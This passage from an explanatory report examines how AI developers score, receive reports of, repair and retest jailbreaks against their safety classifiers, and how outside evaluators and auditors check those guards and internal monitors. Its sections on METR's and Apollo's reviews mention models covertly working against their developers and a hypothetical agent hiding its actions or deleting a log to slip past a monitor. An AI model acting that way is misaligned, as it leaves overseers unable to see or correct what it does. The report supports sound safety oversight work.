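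Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, supports a common scale but warns that CVSS scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair requirements for federal agencies on those scores. The CJS scale has a similar gap, since a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems.

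The newsletter also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their models. It would prefer a neutral owner such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit already developing a score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about ownership also applies to the Forum's proposal.

CNAS recommends scoring the "depth" of a jailbreak, meaning whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. A depth score would be a useful addition to the CJS scale. The UK institute's testers needed only hours to jailbreak Fable for single exchanges but days to extend the jailbreak to agent tasks, and the four CJS axes don't clearly separate those two results.

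A jailbreak's score depends heavily on the choice of axes. An earlier score, from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, runs from 0 to 10 and gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on only one of ten models, from one of five vendors, can score at most 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 6.65. This weighting is sensible for ranking techniques across the industry, but it would understate the risk from a jailbreak that works only on the most dangerous model.

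### How outsiders report a bypass

Most people who find a jailbreak need a public way to report it because, unlike Amazon, they can't call the White House. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, which cautiously supported both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes for such reports.

The agencies recommend that a disclosure programme have a clear scope, so participants know what counts as success. Developers should review the guard themselves and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique ID and tools for copying and sharing the conversation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of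 work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer without mature security management might mishandle the reports it receives.

Few developers had followed this advice a year later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, both required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

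Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks when it redeployed Fable. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, so a researcher might earn more by selling a jailbreak to criminals.

Keeping a jailbreak secret is reasonable while it still works, because publishing it would help attackers. Secrecy is harder to justify after the repair, and it can leave other companies exposed if the technique also works on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert all affected developers and governments, and let the finder publish after a limited period. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to an established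 US centre for coordinating software repairs.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing disclosure processes to AI is bound to fail, partly because it can be unclear who is responsible for a vulnerability. A jailbreak may exploit the model, the classifier and a customer's settings together, so no single company can repair it. Coordination will therefore probably be slower than for ordinary software, but someone still has to receive the vulnerability report.

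### From report to repaired guard

Suppose a researcher reports a technique that gets past a cyber guard, and an engineer reruns the saved conversation 20 times on the current version and finds that the technique works 14 times. The developer then tries the same tasks on weaker models to measure the capability gain, scores the severity, and searches its stored traffic for earlier uses.

If the jailbreak is serious, the developer should protect the model while training a repair. It can send all requests on the affected subject to a fallback model or limit that subject to verified users. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

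Developers usually repair a classifier by retraining it on examples of the attack, along with harmless requests that look similar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that repairs to machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly and can reduce performance. The developer therefore needs to test the retrained classifier on both the attack and ordinary requests.

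The developer runs the original attack 300 times, and the new classifier blocks every attempt. By the rule of three, the miss rate for that attack is probably below 1%. Red-teamers have also written 100 variants of the attack. The developer trained the classifier on 60 of them and held back 40. The classifier blocks all 60 but only 28 of the 40, so 30% of the unfamiliar variants still work. It has mostly learned the wording of the examples, and the developer should retrain it and test it on a fresh set of variants.

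Once the guard passes, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same million ordinary coding requests. The old version flags 500, and the new one flags those and 1,000 more. Reviewers read 300 of the additional requests and find 297 harmless. The repair therefore adds about 990 false alarms and catches about ten more harmful requests, or 99 false alarms per extra catch.

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, this repair is worthwhile. But if the technique reveals only what weaker models already provide, a miss does almost no harm, and the developer interrupts 990 people for very little benefit. Moussouris made essentially this argument about Fable.

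Anthropic's account of its repair covers only part of this procedure. The figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants. Anthropic acknowledged the extra false alarms but didn't say how many. It did have government testers examine the safeguards from before and after the repair, and it says they found both extraordinarily strong.

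The fix for a serious failure should reach all users at the same time, because attackers would otherwise look for accounts that still have the old guard. The developer should also add the attack and its variants to a permanent test set that every later version must pass, and record how long the repair took. The developer could then use those times to check whether its forecasts were realistic, such as Anthropic's 2025 forecast that it would fix many public jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days.

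### When to repeat the full test

Some changes call for repeating the full set of tests, including expert attacks and measurements of misses and false alarms. A developer should list these triggers before release:

- **A new underlying model.** The developer has to rebuild any probe for the new model. A more capable model also makes each miss more dangerous. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have become less reliable on recent models, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, so developers can't carry over their results from an older model.
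- **A retrained guard.** Training a classifier to block one attack can make it miss another that it used to catch, or move its false alarms to a different group of users.
- **A new tool or product.** An agent that can run code may complete an attack that a chatbot could only describe. A new product may also handle a block differently or, like the platforms used by Anthropic's contractors, not run the guard at all.
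- **A change in traffic.** New customers, languages or professions bring requests that the tests didn't include, and a change in the base rate alters how many flags are correct.

A newly published attack method should also count, even if the product hasn't changed. CNAS recommends monthly meetings between US agencies and model providers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

Retraining is the most awkward trigger for a full test, because every repair involves retraining and the test can take weeks. A developer can release an urgent repair after the shorter checks described above, then complete the full test by a fixed deadline. If the developer makes several small repairs in that time, one full test of the latest version can cover them all. Without a deadline, dozens of repairs could make a guard very different from the version that experts attacked.

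The developer can set a numerical threshold for investigating changes in how much traffic a guard flags. A guard that normally flags 0.05% of a million weekly requests raises about 500 flags a week. If the flags are independent, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 45. A week with 1,000 flags therefore needs an explanation, such as a new group of customers or a wave of attacks. A sudden drop also needs one, because attackers who have found a way past the guard no longer set it off.

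## Who checks the guards and the tests

A developer usually chooses the test cases, the grader and the threshold for its own guard, and decides which results to publish. An outsider who wants to verify the result needs to check the guard, the test it passed, and the claim the developer bases on that test, because the claim can be false even when the guard is sound and the test is fair.

### What an outsider needs to see

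Anyone with an account can attack a live guard, as FAR.AI did when it compared four companies' models. But an ordinary user sees only whether an answer comes back, not which stage missed an attack, how close the score came to the threshold, or whether the model's own refusal training stopped the attack. SecureBio found how little refusal training contributed on its DNA-screening task only because it could test a version with the classifiers off.

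Misses in ordinary traffic are harder to check, because an outsider would need a sample of unflagged conversations, and those are private. As a compromise, the outside team can supply a sampling plan and a classifier. The developer runs both on its own servers, approved reviewers label the sample, and the outside team receives counts instead of conversations. The outsiders still have to trust that the sample came from all the traffic.

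Checking a test requires much less access. The outsider needs the cases, the model's answers and the grader's instructions. Suppose a grader marks 950 of 1,000 attacks as failed, but 19 of those 950 succeeded. An expert who regrades a random 100 of the 950 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 19. FAR.AI checked its own grader by hand in a similar way.

The claim is the hardest to check because it also covers whatever the test left out. For example, Anthropic's contractors' platforms ran for a time without its biology classifiers. During that time, a claim that the classifiers protected all access to the model would have been false, even if they had been excellent and fairly tested. To find such a gap, an outsider needs a list of every route to the model, the record of past failures and repair times, and the pass mark set before the results came in.

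Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, makes a similar argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and testing the finished model can't show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but it focused those tests on the models' capabilities.

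### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked a claim Anthropic had made about its monitors. Anthropic had argued in its August Risk Report that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument rested on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The safeguards include monitors that review Claude's work inside the company after it is done, and classifiers that block some of Claude's actions. Unlike most of the guards in earlier sections, which monitor users, these monitor the model itself.

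Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a poor result for the safeguards, because the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable.

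The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Examples can change a judgement because a miss rate counts all misses equally. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 test cases. Many readers would accept that result if the agent had carefully concealed its actions in the other five, but they would think much less of it if the agent had openly deleted a log in one of them.

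A developer has good reason to withhold such examples, since they could show an attacker or a later model what the monitor misses. But the public report alone gave readers too favourable an impression, and they know this only because METR was able to tell them.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes to wording and method and kept all its conclusions.

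METR had attacked some of these monitors directly in March, when a staff member spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. On October 22, METR published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. One or two capable people can therefore learn a lot about a monitor in less than a month if the developer gives them access.

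METR has also disputed Anthropic's reasoning on a different subject, the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones, so it didn't simply accept METR's view.

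### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access resembles an employee's. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the October review, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require narrow redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some safety evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine that evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

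METR's assessment that autumn of how fast Anthropic's models were improving shows how much evidence redaction can remove. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

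METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Under the same terms, an evaluator of a guard might be able to say that its recall is lower than the published figure suggests, but not by how much.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. The table compares these arrangements with government testing.

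| Evaluator | Scope | Publication and redaction | Are guards in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Access could allow it, though the autumn assessment covered the pace of research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information on request | Yes, whether internal safeguards would detect it |
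| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal computations during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and some to the public | Partly, through monitoring of training runs |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Yes, including a planned test of a monitor |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models | No, it checks tests of the model |
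| US and UK government testers | Models and safeguards before release | Developers have published some of the findings | Yes, including classifiers that screen the public's requests |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to evaluators on September 12. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its six-week pilot begins in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

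Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Under the agreement, the team can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, for instance, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that leave no record. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

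The evaluators don't all depend on the developers for money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is a more doubtful case. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings may still be useful, but a public verdict on a guard should come from an evaluator that the developer hasn't recently tried to buy.

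OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so the public will learn more from them about whether monitors catch a misbehaving model than about whether classifiers stop someone seeking help with a weapon. Outside checks of those classifiers come mostly from government teams, hired red-teamers and bug bounty participants.

### Government testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release. Both are taxpayer-funded and can draw on knowledge of weapons and attackers that private evaluators lack. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised designated US government partners earlier access to its models and their safeguards, so that they could attack the safeguards before a broad release. It also promised technical staff and computing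 power for the testing, and said it would share new safeguards built in response to serious jailbreaks so that others could test them.

This is one of the few outside arrangements that explicitly covers public-facing guards. But Anthropic offered it voluntarily, and it applies only to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also doesn't settle who publishes the results. For example, the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable's safeguards from Anthropic's own post, which gave no miss rate or list of attacks.

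The developers' system cards for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 include the UK institute's findings, both failures and successes. Readers learn how many hours a jailbreak took and whether it worked on long tasks. These details are much more useful than a word such as "strong", even when the developer publishes them.

### Audits that companies have promised or must accept

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House accord that companies signed in September. Anthropic describes its part as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which could mean anything from reviewing documents to attacking a classifier for weeks. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31,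 2027, could narrow that range by specifying which guards an auditor must test.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits work well for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, such as repeating the full test after retraining a guard. They are too infrequent to be the only check on the guard itself, because a developer may release several models and dozens of repairs between audits.

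The European Commission's powers are stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Because a model and its guards reach customers together, an evaluation could include attacks on the guards. But the Commission could also test the model's abilities with its guards switched off, which would show how much harm a miss could do but not how often the guards miss.

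Requiring a company to hire an auditor or accept an evaluation doesn't ensure that anyone tests its guards. To require such a test, the accord's standards, the Illinois audits or the Commission's evaluations would have to specify the guard, the kind of attacker and the version to attack. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework sets no threshold for passing.

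### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. He also thinks METR has too few people, and he points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

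METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. But social ties could affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and readers can't see the ones it didn't think of. The best remedy is to have several evaluators with different backers and backgrounds examine the same guard, since they are less likely to miss the same problems.

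The objection about staff numbers is weaker for guards than for alignment, because a small team can show that a guard isn't ready. A few people working for days or weeks have found serious weaknesses in guards at both companies. Showing that a guard is ready takes hundreds of hours of failed attacks, which a small team can't easily provide.

Revocable access is the most serious of the three problems. If Anthropic expelled METR, everyone would notice and the company would lose trust. A developer that refused one dataset or delayed one log would attract much less attention. Transluce's plan to publish its refused requests addresses this directly, and other evaluators could easily do the same. Only a legal right of access, such as the Commission's, prevents a developer from refusing altogether.

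### Verdicts that only the developer publishes

A developer that controls publication can publish only the favourable verdicts from its testers. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of judging a weak guard favourably. If four testers judge it independently, the chance of at least one favourable verdict is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, so the developer will usually have something good to report.

Developers can fix this without revealing anything dangerous. They can name every outside tester before the work starts and let each one publish at least a short conclusion that states how long the tester had and which version it attacked. If a tester then publishes nothing, readers will know to ask why.

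Publishing more than that carries some risk, because a working jailbreak helps attackers, and a guard's exact threshold or a list of the topics it handles badly may help them too. Evaluators who hold such material also become targets. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys this year and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

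But most of the information a reader needs to judge a test would help attackers very little. This includes the number of cases, who wrote them, how the grader performed, how many hours the red team spent and how many attacks succeeded.

Developers keep secrets from competitors as well as attackers. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason has some force for research methods but much less for a guard's miss rate, which would do little to help rivals build a stronger model.

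### Claims that someone can prove wrong

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public, because the field can't develop proper standards if outsiders have to rely on private judgement.

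Her objection is strong for alignment but weaker for guards against misuse, where a precise claim is easy to write. An outsider with the guard and the test set can check a claim such as "This version catches at least 95% of the cases in this set, at a false-positive rate below 0.1%." Anthropic's assurance about its revised biology classifier came without a figure, so nobody could refute it.

Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluation around such claims: the developer states its safety claims, the evaluators try to verify or falsify them, and the public gets a report. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design with four claims, including that any reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company would be detectable. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have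 little influence on the developer's decisions. The developer should therefore attach a consequence to any claim about a guard, such as delaying the release if the evaluators refute it.

### Secret test sets held by someone else

A developer can seal its own test set, as suggested in the section on measuring misses, but outsiders have to trust that it never looked at the cases. If a third party writes and holds the cases, the developer can't train on them before the first test. The third party can also run the same cases on several companies' guards, which would make their miss rates comparable.

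A guard has to read the test cases to score them, so a developer that runs the guard on its own servers can record every case. The holder of the test could run a frozen copy of the guard on a separate machine, or retire each case after one use. Retiring cases is simpler but requires a steady supply of new ones, which is expensive in fields such as virology, where few people can write them.

Repeated attempts can also make a secret test set unreliable. If the pass mark is 97% recall on 200 cases, a guard with a true recall of 95% has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten equally good versions that make independent mistakes, at least one will pass about 73% of the time, although none of them meets the standard. The holder of the test set should limit the number of submissions, publish how many each developer used, and test the winning version again on fresh cases.

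Other researchers can't check a secret test set for errors. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. The holder could let a second organisation check a random sample of the cases under the same secrecy, and publish old cases once they are no longer useful or dangerous.

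### Model cards for guards that companies buy

Many companies rely on a guard that someone else built, so they can't see its training data and may not know which attacks the vendor tried. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argued for publishing model cards when OpenAI released one for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. Their reasoning applies to any guard that one organisation makes and another depends on.

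A useful card would give recall and the false-positive rate at several thresholds, broken down by language and type of harm. Precision alone can mislead a buyer whose traffic has a different base rate of harmful cases. If a vendor reports that 72% of flags were correct, a buyer whose traffic has a tenth the share of harmful cases should expect only about 20% to be correct, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. With those two rates, the buyer can calculate precision for its own traffic before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

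The card should also list the guard's exact version, who wrote and labelled the test cases, how long attackers spent on the guard, and what they achieved. When the vendor retrains the guard, it should issue a new card and tell customers which tests it hasn't yet rerun. Otherwise a company could install an automatic update and go on relying on measurements of a guard it no longer runs.

A card is still the vendor's account of its own product. A buyer can check part of it by running the guard silently on its own traffic for a few weeks and reviewing a sample of what it flags and what it lets through. Most small companies could not also pay experts to attack the guard, so they would benefit most from a shared secret test. The card would show the test holder's result beside the vendor's.
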